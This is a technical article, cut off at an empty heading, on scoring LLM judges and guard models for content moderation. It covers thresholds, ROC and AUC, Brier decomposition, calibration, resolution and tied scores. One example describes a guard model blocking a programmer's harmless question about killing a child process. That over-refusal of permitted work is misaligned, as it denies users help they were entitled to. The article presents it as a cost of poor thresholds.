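# Can the scores of language model judges support thresholds at very low false positive rates?

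## Judges, scores and thresholds

A judge is a language model that has been prompted or trained to score, compare or classify text. Companies use judges to grade other models' answers, look for mistakes in the logs of automated agents and screen what people type into chatbots. A guard model is a judge that screens text by labelling it safe or unsafe. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which the guard model classifies the user's message, the chatbot's reply, or both, and the software blocks whatever is labelled unsafe. Most guard models decide whether text is safe before they name a category of harm.

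A judge's label is usually based on a numerical score. The operator picks a threshold, and the software blocks every message that scores at or above it. Where false alarms cause serious problems, the threshold has to be high enough that the software blocks only 1% or even 0.1% of harmless messages. That works only if the judge's scores still separate harmful messages from harmless ones at the very top of the scale, and it is not at all obvious that they do.

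### One message, start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot how to kill a child process, which in computing means stopping a program that another program has started. Before the chatbot answers, the software puts the message into a prompt for the guard model:

> Decide whether the message below asks for help with violence, weapons or other serious harm. Answer with one word, Safe or Unsafe.
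>
> Message: "How do I kill a child process that ignores the stop signal?"

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guard model gives this message a score of 0.30 on a scale where 1 means certainly unsafe. If the threshold is 0.50, the message passes and the programmer gets an answer, but if it is 0.20, the software blocks the message and the programmer sees a refusal for no good reason.

A threshold of 0.50 has no special justification, although many interfaces use it by default. Husain and Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, imagine a judge that scores every bad case 0.40 and every good case 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate the cases perfectly, while the default of 0.50 would miss every bad case.

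### Three ways to get a score

The simplest way to get a score from a judge is to ask for one in the prompt. The operator adds a line such as "then give the probability, from 0 to 100, that the message is unsafe", and the model writes "30". This is stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. It needs no special access, since the number arrives as ordinary text. Some prompts instead ask how sure the model is of its own verdict. The operator must then subtract the number from 100% when the verdict is safe, so "Safe, 70% sure" becomes a harm score of 0.30.

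A token-based score skips the written number and uses the probabilities from which the model picks its words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each one it computes a raw number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. For a verdict only two of them matter, so the operator keeps those and rescales them to sum to one. In the form Liu and colleagues use, with *z* for the logit of each label:

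$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

If "Safe" has a logit of 2.00 and "Unsafe" has a logit of 1.15, the score is 0.30. The model would most likely write "Safe", and someone reading only the text would not learn that "Unsafe" was also a real possibility. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) ends the prompt with the opening of a data field named "classification" to make sure that the next token is the verdict.

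In real output, one verdict can have several spellings. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, shows what the older model GPT-4o returned when a user asked whether a cashew apple is a berry: 67.9% for "no", 32.1% for "yes", and tiny amounts for "Yes" and for "no" with a space before it. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) add up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict before they rescale. In this example the correction is negligible, and the score for "yes" stays at 32.1%. GPT-4.1 gave the same written answer, "no", but with only 9.5% on "yes".

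The formula depends only on the gap between the two logits, and it flattens quickly as the gap grows. A gap of 6 gives 0.998 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995, but both round to 1.00 at two decimals. This crowding near the ends of the scale is called saturation, and it is common. Liu and colleagues plotted the scores of four guard models on one set of test prompts, and for three of the models, most predictions had a confidence between 90% and 100%. An operator who has the logits can avoid the loss from rounding by setting the threshold on the gap itself. Any rescaling that keeps the cases in the same order allows the same decisions, and the gap does this.

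In sampled agreement, the operator runs the same prompt several times, with the randomness of ordinary text generation left on, and counts the verdicts. If 3 runs out of 10 return "Unsafe", the score is 0.30. This method needs neither a written number nor token probabilities. However, ten runs can produce only eleven different scores, and a hundred runs cost a hundred times as much as one. For a judge that answers without reasoning first, the count is a noisy estimate of the token probability, and Gulati and Wunder describe a single sampled verdict as a one-bit version of it. Sampling is worth the cost when the provider hides the token probabilities or when the model reasons before answering.

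### What reasoning changes

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The operator can still obtain all three scores in principle, but a token-based score is then the probability of "Unsafe" given both the message and that reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so this request is dangerous", the probability will be close to 1, however doubtful the case looked at the start. Another run might reach the opposite verdict and give it an equally high probability. Repeated runs average over these different lines of reasoning, while a token-based score from a single run reflects only one.

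Chegini and colleagues traced the effect by stopping a model after each token of its reasoning and recording the verdict probability. In one case, the probability of "unsafe" for a harmless message rose from 9% to 99% over the course of the reasoning. Across their safety tests, a fine-tuned model gave mostly scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 when it reasoned. Without reasoning, it gave more moderate scores, many of them between 0.3 and 0.7. Its mistakes after reasoning were therefore often at the very top of the scale, where a strict threshold would be set.

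### False positives, recall and the ROC curve

At a given threshold, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that the judge flags, and recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Neither rate depends on how common harmful cases are. Raising the threshold lowers each rate or leaves it unchanged, so the operator gives up recall to get fewer false alarms.

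The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic") shows the whole trade. For every possible threshold it plots the false positive rate on the horizontal axis against recall on the vertical one. A judge that guesses at random traces the diagonal, and a perfect one goes straight up the left edge and then along the top. Recall at 1% FPR is the height of the curve close to that left edge: the most recall that any threshold achieves while the false positive rate stays at or below 1%. To find it with 1,000 harmless test messages, one sorts them by score and sets the threshold just above the eleventh-highest, so that at most ten are false alarms. The share of harmful test messages at or above that threshold is the answer. (If many harmless cases share the top score, there may be no usable threshold there at all.)

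Studies more often report the area under the whole curve, or AUC. The AUC is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. It also equals the average recall over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range from 0 to 1% can change it by at most 0.01. This makes the AUC a poor guide to performance at very low false positive rates. For example, a judge that scores 2% of harmless messages above every harmful one and ranks everything else perfectly has an AUC of 0.98, but its recall at 1% FPR is zero. A judge that catches 60% of harmful messages with no false alarms and does no better than chance on the rest has an AUC of only 0.80, but it is a much better choice for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

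Gulati and Wunder prove a related result for reviewers with limited time. In their setting a judge ranks a model's answers, and people check the fraction *m* that looks worst. Let *R(m)* be the share of all errors that fall in that fraction, and π the share of answers that are wrong. Then

$$\int_0^1 R(m)\,dm = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUC}$$

The formula holds because reviewers see a wrong answer at every budget larger than the share of answers ranked as worse than it. Averaged over the wrong answers, that share includes half of the other wrong answers and a fraction 1 − AUC of the correct ones. An 80% budget therefore counts as much as a 5% budget, though hardly anybody reviews 80% of a model's output. In one of their experiments, on school mathematics problems, the AUC did not establish a difference between the judge's token-based score and a score computed from the model's internal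 activations. But when reviewers could check only 5% of the answers, the internal score found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the judge gets right, has the same weakness, because it describes a single threshold, usually the default. The reasoning model in Chegini and colleagues' safety tests was 84.8% accurate on the XSTest test set. At the default threshold, it caught 97.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 17.9% of the safe ones, but it caught no unsafe responses when the false positive rate was held to 1%.

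### Rare harms and the cost of 1%

A false positive rate of 1% sounds strict. Whether it is depends on how rare the harmful cases are. Imagine a service that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A guard model with 40% recall at 1% FPR catches 400 of the harmful requests. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which makes 9,990 false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 400 out of 10,390, or about 4%. In general, with a share π of harmful cases, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

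$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The 40% is the average recall at 1% FPR that Chegini and colleagues measured for their fine-tuned safety classifier when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning, average recall fell to 13.8%. The table applies their averages to the imagined million requests.

| Threshold | Recall | FPR | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
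|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (0.50), with reasoning | 76.9% | 15.3% | 769 | 152,847 | 0.5% |
| Set for 1% FPR, with reasoning | 13.8% | 1% | 138 | 9,990 | 1.4% |
| Set for 1% FPR, without reasoning | 40.0% | 1% | 400 | 9,990 | 3.9% |
| Set for 0.1% FPR, if recall stayed at 40% | 40.0% | 0.1% | 400 | 999 | 28.6% |

The last row is hypothetical and optimistic, since a stricter threshold normally lowers recall. Even in that row, more than two in three alarms are false. For half the alarms to be correct at 40% recall, the guard model could flag only about one in 2,500 harmless requests. Accuracy is not a useful measure in this example, because a guard model that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, which is higher than the 98.9% accuracy of the one that catches 400 harmful requests.

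### Which scores an operator can get

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can read every logit and compute all three scores. Providers of commercial APIs choose what to return, and they increasingly leave out token probabilities for the strongest models.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings that request log probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) unless the model's reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they offer no token-based score. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for GPT-6 Astra, which also does not support a custom temperature (the setting that controls how much repeated runs vary). The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November 2026, does not mention log probabilities. In October 2026, OpenAI's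 *Create chat completion* still listed the older GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which answer without a separate reasoning stage, with no shutdown date.

With these GPT-6 models, an operator can therefore get reasoning or token probabilities, but not both. Chegini and colleagues used open models to measure the probability of the verdict token after the reasoning. That isn't possible with these GPT-6 models, so the remaining options are stated confidence and sampled agreement. Commercial interfaces that do return token probabilities may return only some of them. Gulati and Wunder mention one that returns only the 20 most likely tokens. Whenever "Safe" is not among those 20, the rescaled score for "Unsafe" is exactly 1.

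As of 2025, Google's Gemini models did not return log probabilities through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface, according to a reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum. Gemini's own interface may differ. Operators who use that interface, or Anthropic's Claude, need to check the documentation for the exact model and reasoning setting.

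Since the autumn of 2026, providers have also sold decision models, which answer a fixed question with a probability and write no text. TypeSafe's Jev started the trend. OpenAI released its Decisions API, built on GPT-6 Luna, in October, and Google released a similar service in November. *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) describes Google's service as calibrated, meaning that its probabilities should match how often things turn out to be true. It is less clear how finely the scores of these models are graded. *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification* (Owen, 2026) cites the developer Simon Willison, who reported that Jev and OpenAI's model return only 1.0 or 0.0 to yes-or-no questions, while Gemini gave him values such as 0.92 and 0.05. If a score has only two values, the operator has no threshold to choose. But Willison's published example for OpenAI, in *Release* (2026),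 was easy. He asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, and got 0.0. Husain and Saha gave six decision models, including OpenAI's, the harder task of finding errors in 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. They report gains from tuning the threshold, which would be hard to explain if the scores were all 0 or 1.

Levin (2026) notes in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai* that OpenAI advises developers to set thresholds on labelled examples from their own application. A hundred examples are enough to find a sensible middle threshold, but too few to find one for a 1% false positive rate, because a single false positive among them already makes the rate 1% or more.

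## What calibration, resolution and sharpness measure

An operator who needs a threshold at a 1% false positive rate learns little from knowing that a score is calibrated. A perfectly calibrated score can be the same for every message, and then no threshold can separate one message from another. Similarly, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, somebody who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. This limitation applies to Google's description of its decision service as calibrated, and to the many papers on language models that report a calibration error as evidence that a confidence score is trustworthy.

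Machine learning took the terms calibration, resolution and sharpness from forecasting. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Resolution is how much the observed frequencies at different score values differ from the overall frequency, or base rate. Sharpness is how far the scores lie from the base rate toward 0 or 1, whether or not they are right. Calibration and resolution are both components of the Brier score.

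### The Brier score and Murphy's decomposition

Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950 as a check on weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome. With *p* for the score of a case and *y* for its outcome (1 if the message is harmful, 0 if it is harmless),

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. A message that the judge scores at 0.80 adds 0.04 to the sum of squared errors if it is harmful and 0.64 if it is harmless.

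In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, for scores that take only finitely many values. His derivation was long. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) has a short one, which goes as follows. Put all cases with the same score into one group. Group *k* has the score *p*<sub>k</sub> and contains a share *w*<sub>k</sub> of all cases, and a share *q*<sub>k</sub> of the group is positive. Let π be the share of positives overall. The positives in the group each contribute (1 − *p*<sub>k</sub>)² and the negatives *p*<sub>k</sub>², so the group's average is

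$$q_k(1-p_k)^2 + (1-q_k)\,p_k^2 \;=\; (q_k-p_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$$

Multiplying out the brackets on each side confirms that the two are equal. The first term on the right vanishes when the score equals the observed rate in the group. The second depends only on how mixed the group is, and no choice of *p*<sub>k</sub> can change it. Averaged over all groups, the second term is

$$\sum_k w_k q_k(1-q_k) = \pi(1-\pi) - \sum_k w_k (q_k-\pi)^2$$

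because the group rates average to π. Putting the pieces together gives Murphy's result:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

with

$$\text{reliability} = \sum_k w_k(q_k-p_k)^2, \qquad \text{resolution} = \sum_k w_k(q_k-\pi)^2, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \pi(1-\pi)$$

Despite its name, the reliability term is better when lower: it is zero for a calibrated score and grows with miscalibration. Resolution is better when higher. It is zero if every group has the same share of positives, and it reaches its maximum, which equals the uncertainty, if each group contains only positives or only negatives. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every judge on the same test set.

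Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the terms a more practical interpretation. Suppose the operator recalibrates the judge by replacing each score with the observed rate in its group. Reliability is how much this lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty is the Brier score of a constant score equal to the base rate, and resolution is how much the recalibrated judge improves on it.

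In a test set of 1,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, the uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If Judge A gives every message a score of 0.10, all the messages form one group. Reliability is zero because the score equals the group's rate of harmful messages, and resolution is zero because that rate equals the base rate. The Brier score is therefore 0.09, the same as the uncertainty.

Judge B gives 100 messages a score of 0.80, and 60 of these are harmful. It gives the other 900 a score of 0.05, and 40 of those are harmful, a rate of 0.044. Then

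- reliability = 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.60)² + 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.044)² = 0.0040
- resolution = 0.1 × (0.60 − 0.10)² + 0.9 × (0.044 − 0.10)² = 0.0278
- Brier score = 0.0040 − 0.0278 + 0.09 = 0.0663 (before rounding the parts)

Judge B is overconfident at the top and still much better than Judge A. Recalibration would bring its Brier score down to 0.0622.

### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate of positives against the score. Judge B has two points, at (0.80, 0.60) and (0.05, 0.044). If the score were calibrated, both would lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the score is too high, and Judge B's upper point is 0.20 below the diagonal.

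Adding a horizontal line at the base rate, here 0.10, lets the diagram show resolution too. A point's squared vertical distance from the diagonal is its contribution to reliability, and its squared vertical distance from the horizontal line is its contribution to resolution. Judge A's single point sits where the two lines cross.

Both contributions must be weighted by the number of cases at each score, so a good diagram shows these counts in a histogram underneath. Judge B's histogram has one bar of 100 cases and another of 900. Without it, a reader could easily assume that the two points matter equally. The histogram also gives an idea of how far to trust each point, since a point based on fewer cases is less reliable. Strict thresholds lie at the top of the scale, where the bars are usually short if harm is rare.

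### Sharpness

The histogram of scores alone is enough to judge sharpness. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes calibration as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, and sharpness as a property of the forecasts only. The paper is about forecasts of quantities such as wind speed, where a sharp forecast is a narrow range. For a yes-or-no question, a sharp score is close to 0 or 1, and the variance of the scores is a simple measure of sharpness.

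Sharpness does not measure quality. Suppose we reassign Judge B's 1,000 scores to the messages at random. The histogram does not change, so the sharpness stays the same, but about 10% of the messages in each group are now harmful. Resolution falls to about zero, reliability rises to 0.051, and the Brier score is 0.141, far worse than that of Judge A, which has no sharpness.

Sharpness is informative only when the score is calibrated. Each group's score then equals its observed rate, so the variance of the scores is the resolution. For miscalibrated scores, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* proves that resolution is the variance of the scores after recalibration. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend maximizing sharpness subject to calibration. A judge whose scores cluster at 0.00 and 1.00 is sharp but not necessarily calibrated. For example, reasoning made Chegini and colleagues'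 safety classifier sharper but eliminated most of its recall at 1% FPR.

(Readers of the older literature should check the definition. As Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, recounts, one early decomposition of the Brier score uses "sharpness" for uncertainty minus resolution, and nobody can compute that without the outcomes.)

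### Expected calibration error

Machine learning papers report the expected calibration error, or ECE, more often than Murphy's terms. To compute it, one cuts the scale from 0 to 1 into *M* bins of equal width, often 10 or 15. In each bin one takes the average score and the observed rate, and then averages the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{observed rate}_m - \text{average score}_m\,\bigr|$$

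ECE is similar to Murphy's reliability term, but it uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones. It doesn't measure resolution. Judge B's ECE is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.0056 = 0.025 and Judge A's is zero, so ECE ranks Judge A higher even though its scores carry no information about any message.

*JUCAL* (2026) points out that a classifier can reach a perfect ECE by ignoring its input and giving every case the same base-rate probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes the same weakness where the score is a model's confidence in its own answers: always stating the overall accuracy pushes the ECE toward zero. The Brier score, for which lower is better, does not have this fault, because it is a proper scoring rule. If a message has a probability *q* of being harmful and the judge reports *p*, the expected Brier score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which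 is lowest at *p* = *q*. A judge whose estimate of *q* is closer than the base rate therefore gets a higher expected score if it reports the base rate instead.

A perfectly calibrated score can still lose a lot of information. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, one positive 90% of the time and the other 10%. A constant score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while a score that tells the two kinds apart has a Brier score of 0.09. The difference of 0.16 is the information lost by the constant score. Recalibration can't restore it, because recalibration has only the score to work with.

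A low ECE is even easier to achieve when harms are rare. In the imagined service with 1,000 harmful requests in a million, a guard model that scores every request 0.00 has an ECE of only 0.001. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which accuracy is high and a model that is always highly confident gets a deceptively low ECE. The problem also occurs in practice. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence and sampled agreement had nearly the same ECE, although agreement had more than twice the resolution.

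A judge with a good ECE on the test set may also be poorly calibrated in deployment. Suppose half the test messages are harmful, and 90% of those that score 0.90 are harmful. Harmful messages are then nine times as likely as harmless ones to get this score. If the operator deploys the judge where one message in 1,000 is harmful, and nothing else changes, only about 0.9% of the messages that score 0.90 are harmful, so the score is too high by a factor of about 100. Recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

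This miscalibration does not harm an operator who sets the threshold on labelled examples. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that a recalibration that never reverses the order of two scores does not change the ROC curve, apart from the treatment of ties. Calibration matters when people read the score as a probability, for instance when they block everything above 0.90 because they believe nine in ten of those messages are harmful.

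### Resolution at the top of the scale

Resolution is more relevant to a threshold than calibration is, because a better-informed forecast has higher resolution, as Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008). But resolution is an average over all scores, and an operator at 1% FPR needs the information near the threshold.

The test set has 900 harmless messages, so a 1% false positive rate (FPR) allows nine false alarms. Judge B's top group contains 40 harmless messages, so flagging that group gives an FPR of 4.4%. The only threshold within the limit therefore flags nothing, and recall at 1% FPR is zero.

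Judge C is like Judge B except that it splits the top group in two. It gives the highest score to 30 messages, 29 of them harmful, and the second-highest score to 70 messages, 31 of them harmful. An operator can flag only the 30 messages with the highest score, which catches 29% of the harmful messages with one false alarm, an FPR of 0.11%.

Judge D keeps Judge B's top group whole and splits the bottom group into two, one with 35 harmful messages out of 100 and the other with 5 out of 800. This improvement helps a reviewer who wants to find nearly all the harmful messages. It changes nothing at 1% FPR, because Judge D still doesn't separate the 40 harmless messages in the top group from the 60 harmful ones.

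| Judge | Harmful / all messages at each score, highest first | Resolution | Brier score after recalibration | AUC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100/1,000 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.50 | 0% |
| B | 60/100, 40/900 | 0.0278 | 0.0622 | 0.78 | 0% |
| C | 29/30, 31/70, 40/900 | 0.0335 | 0.0565 | 0.78 | 29% |
| D | 60/100, 35/100, 5/800 | 0.0383 | 0.0517 | 0.93 | 0% |

Judge D has the highest resolution, the lowest Brier score and by far the highest AUC, but it is useless to this operator. Only Judge C meets the operator's needs, and its AUC is barely higher than Judge B's.

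A little algebra shows where the discrepancy comes from. When a judge splits one group into two, with shares *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub> of all cases and rates *q*<sub>1</sub> and *q*<sub>2</sub>, resolution rises by

$$\frac{w_1 w_2}{w_1+w_2}\,(q_1-q_2)^2$$

Judge C's split produces the larger difference in rates, 0.97 against 0.44, while Judge D's is 0.35 against 0.006. But the weight on that difference is 0.021 for Judge C and 0.089 for Judge D. The weight is always smaller than the smaller of the two shares, so splitting off a tiny group at the top adds little to resolution, however pure the group is. Resolution is an average over all cases, and most cases are nowhere near a strict threshold, so a high value does not show that a judge works well at one.

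Judge C's advantage is also estimated from few messages. In that group, 29 of 30 messages were harmful, so a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of harmful messages runs from about 0.83 to 0.99.

### Bins, and how to do without them

The four judges have at most three score values each, so messages with equal scores are easy to group. Token-based scores computed from unrounded logits differ for almost every message, so almost every group contains only one message. When every group contains one message, each observed rate is 0 or 1, and Murphy's formula gives the maximum resolution of 0.09 for any judge, even one that scores at random.

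The usual remedy is to sort the scores into bins and treat each bin as a group. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe) showed that the three terms no longer add up to the Brier score if scores vary within a bin. Two more terms are needed, one for the variance of the scores within bins and one for their covariance with the outcomes. For 4,928 forecasts of Pacific sea surface temperature, the sum of the three terms exceeded the true Brier score of 0.19 by up to 25% when there were few bins. Resolution was necessarily zero with one bin and grew with the number of bins.

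The error can matter for language models too. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used ten equal bins, and for stated confidence the three terms combined differed from the Brier score by 0.003 to 0.006. That difference is similar in size to Judge B's entire reliability term, which is 0.004.

Equal-width bins are especially unhelpful when scores are saturated. With ten bins, nearly all messages fall into the first or last bin. Any score differences that could support a strict threshold lie within the last bin, where binned resolution cannot measure them.

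The shape of a reliability diagram also depends on the choice of bins. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from the summer of 2016. The same forecasts produced drastically different curves with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins. Their alternative, CORP, determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that the true rate of positives never falls as the score rises, and uses isotonic regression to find the best-fitting rates under that constraint.

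The algorithm sorts the cases by score and lists their outcomes, say 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two and replaces both with their average. Cases with equal scores start out pooled. In this example, the first 1 and the 0 after it both become ½. The next 0 is lower than ½, so it joins them, and all three become ⅓. The result is 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1, where no value is lower than the one before it. Each run of equal values is a bin, so the number of bins and their edges don't have to be chosen by hand.

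Dimitriadis and colleagues use these recalibrated values to compute three terms, called miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, as differences between Brier scores, as Siegert suggested. The terms always add up exactly, and the first two are never negative. They equal Murphy's terms if the observed rates already rise with the score, as they do for all four judges above. If the rates fall, CORP gives a more sensible answer. For example, a judge that scores every harmful message 0 and every harmless one 1 has the maximum resolution by Murphy's formula, which ignores direction, but its discrimination under CORP is zero because isotonic regression pools all the messages into one group. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) also states a bin-free version of the decomposition based on isotonic regression.

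The Niamey forecasts show why it is useful to measure miscalibration and discrimination separately. A leading European weather model had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 of a constant forecast. Its discrimination of 0.044 means it contained information, but its miscalibration was larger, at 0.066. A statistically corrected version of the model had a better Brier score, 0.232, because its miscalibration was only 0.018, but its discrimination fell to 0.030. Somebody choosing a threshold from past data would have had reason to prefer the uncorrected forecast for its higher discrimination.

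CORP removes the arbitrary bins, but its estimates are still somewhat optimistic. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that decompositions computed on a sample overstate how much recalibration could improve the score. CORP's isotonic regression uses the test outcomes to recalibrate, and because the discrimination term cannot be negative, it will be slightly above zero by chance even for a random judge. Isotonic regression also creates ties where the fitted curve is flat, so an operator should use the recalibrated values to evaluate the score and the original values to set the threshold.

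### Murphy diagrams

Since averaging over the whole scale is what hides the tail, it helps to look at the average before anyone takes it. A Murphy diagram does this. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, recommend it alongside the reliability diagram and the ROC curve. For each threshold θ between 0 and 1, it shows the average cost of flagging every case that scores above θ, when a false alarm costs 2θ and a miss costs 2(1 − θ). In terms of the two error rates,

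$$M(\theta) = 2\theta\,(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(\theta) + 2(1-\theta)\,\pi\,\bigl(1-\text{recall}(\theta)\bigr)$$

with a small extra term, omitted here, for cases that score exactly θ. The costs are chosen so that θ is the right threshold for a calibrated score. At θ = 0.9, a false alarm costs nine times as much as a miss, and flagging a message pays off only if it is more than 90% likely to be harmful. At θ = 0.5 the height of the curve is the ordinary error rate. The area under the whole curve is the Brier score.

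For the four judges, after recalibration, the curve has these heights:

| Judge | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.160 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| C | 0.080 | 0.072 | 0.016 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.020 |

At θ = 0.2, Judge D is clearly the best. At θ = 0.9, Judges A, B and D have the same loss as flagging nothing, and only Judge C has a lower one. The reduction is small in absolute terms, because all losses are small when θ is near 1, but it is a fifth of the total. Judge D's lower Brier score comes entirely from thresholds below 0.35.

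The curve for the original scores can look different, because it includes the loss from treating them as true probabilities. At θ = 0.7, Judge B's score of 0.80 leads the operator to flag a group that is only 60% harmful. The loss is 0.080, against 0.060 for flagging nothing. Dimitriadis and colleagues report a real example from solar flare forecasts. A forecast from Trinity College Dublin did better than one from the Korean Space Weather Agency at thresholds up to about 0.30, and worse above 0.50. The Dublin forecast had the better discrimination term (0.052 against 0.035) and the higher ROC curve, but it was poorly calibrated. They prove that for calibrated forecasts, Murphy curves cross exactly as often as ROC curves do, so recalibrating both forecasts would have removed the crossing. An operator who sets thresholds on labelled data should therefore draw the diagram from recalibrated scores.

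The logarithmic score gives more weight to the extremes, but it can't replace the diagram. It is −log *p* for a positive case and −log(1 − *p*) for a negative one, which amounts to averaging over the Murphy curve with weights proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)) that grow toward both ends. In the four-judge example it makes the problem worse. After recalibration, Judge D, which is excellent at the low end, scores 0.162 and Judge C scores 0.216 (lower is better). The average can also be infinite, as it was for the Korean forecast, and a single flare on a day with a forecast of exactly zero is enough to cause this. A guard model whose scores round to 0.00 and 1.00 risks the same result.

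A judge whose curve is below another's at every threshold is better for every user and under every proper scoring rule. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), whose *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* extends the theory from yes-or-no outcomes to quantities, regard such cases as very rare in practice. Usually the operator has to decide which part of the diagram matters.

For a limit on the false positive rate, the part of the Murphy diagram that matters depends on the base rate, and it is not always on the right. In the test set of 1,000 messages, one in ten is harmful, and Judge C's usable group lies near the top of the scale. In the imagined service with one harmful request in 1,000, a guard model with 40% recall at 1% FPR produces about 25 false alarms for each harmful request it catches. An operator who finds that worthwhile must consider a miss at least 25 times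 as bad as a false alarm, which puts θ below 0.04. A threshold that looks strict by its false positive rate is then at the far left of the diagram, in a range that receives 4% of the weight in the Brier score.

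## What tied scores do to a threshold

Judge B caught no harmful messages at a 1% false positive rate because 40 harmless messages were tied with 60 harmful ones at its top score. Stated confidence, sampled agreement and rounded token-based scores often produce large ties like this.

### How many thresholds a score allows

If a score takes *V* different values on a test set and the software flags every message at or above a threshold, moving the threshold within the gap between two neighbouring values doesn't change which messages are flagged. The software can flag the messages with the top value, the top two values, and so on down to all of them, so it has *V* options besides flagging nothing. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) states the same bound for systems that handle confident cases automatically and send the rest to people, where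 *V* confidence values give at most *V* non-trivial operating points, however well the score ranks the cases. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) counts one fewer, leaving out the option of flagging everything.

Whether a judge can support a strict threshold depends less on how many different scores it uses than on how many harmless messages share the highest score any of them receives, *h*. A threshold above *h* gives an FPR of zero. A threshold at or below *h* flags every harmless message that scores *h*, so the smallest non-zero FPR is the share of harmless messages with that score. If this share is over the operator's limit, the threshold has to go above *h*, and recall is then the share of harmful messages that score above *h*. A judge with only two scores can therefore work at 1% FPR if no more than 1% of harmless messages get the higher one, while a judge with a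 hundred scores can fail if more than 1% of harmless messages tie at *h*.

If 3% of harmless messages and 60% of harmful ones share the top score, the ROC curve's first point after (0, 0) is (3%, 60%). Recall at 1% FPR is therefore zero, although the judge catches most of the harmful messages at 3%.

A medical example has almost the same numbers. *Proper likelihood ratio based ROC curves for general binary classification problems* (2018) uses data from radiological exams of 109 patients, each rated on a five-level scale. The top level contains 33 of the 51 diseased patients and 2 of the 58 healthy ones, so the smallest non-zero FPR that any threshold can give is 3.4%, at a recall of 65%.

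### The straight line between two points

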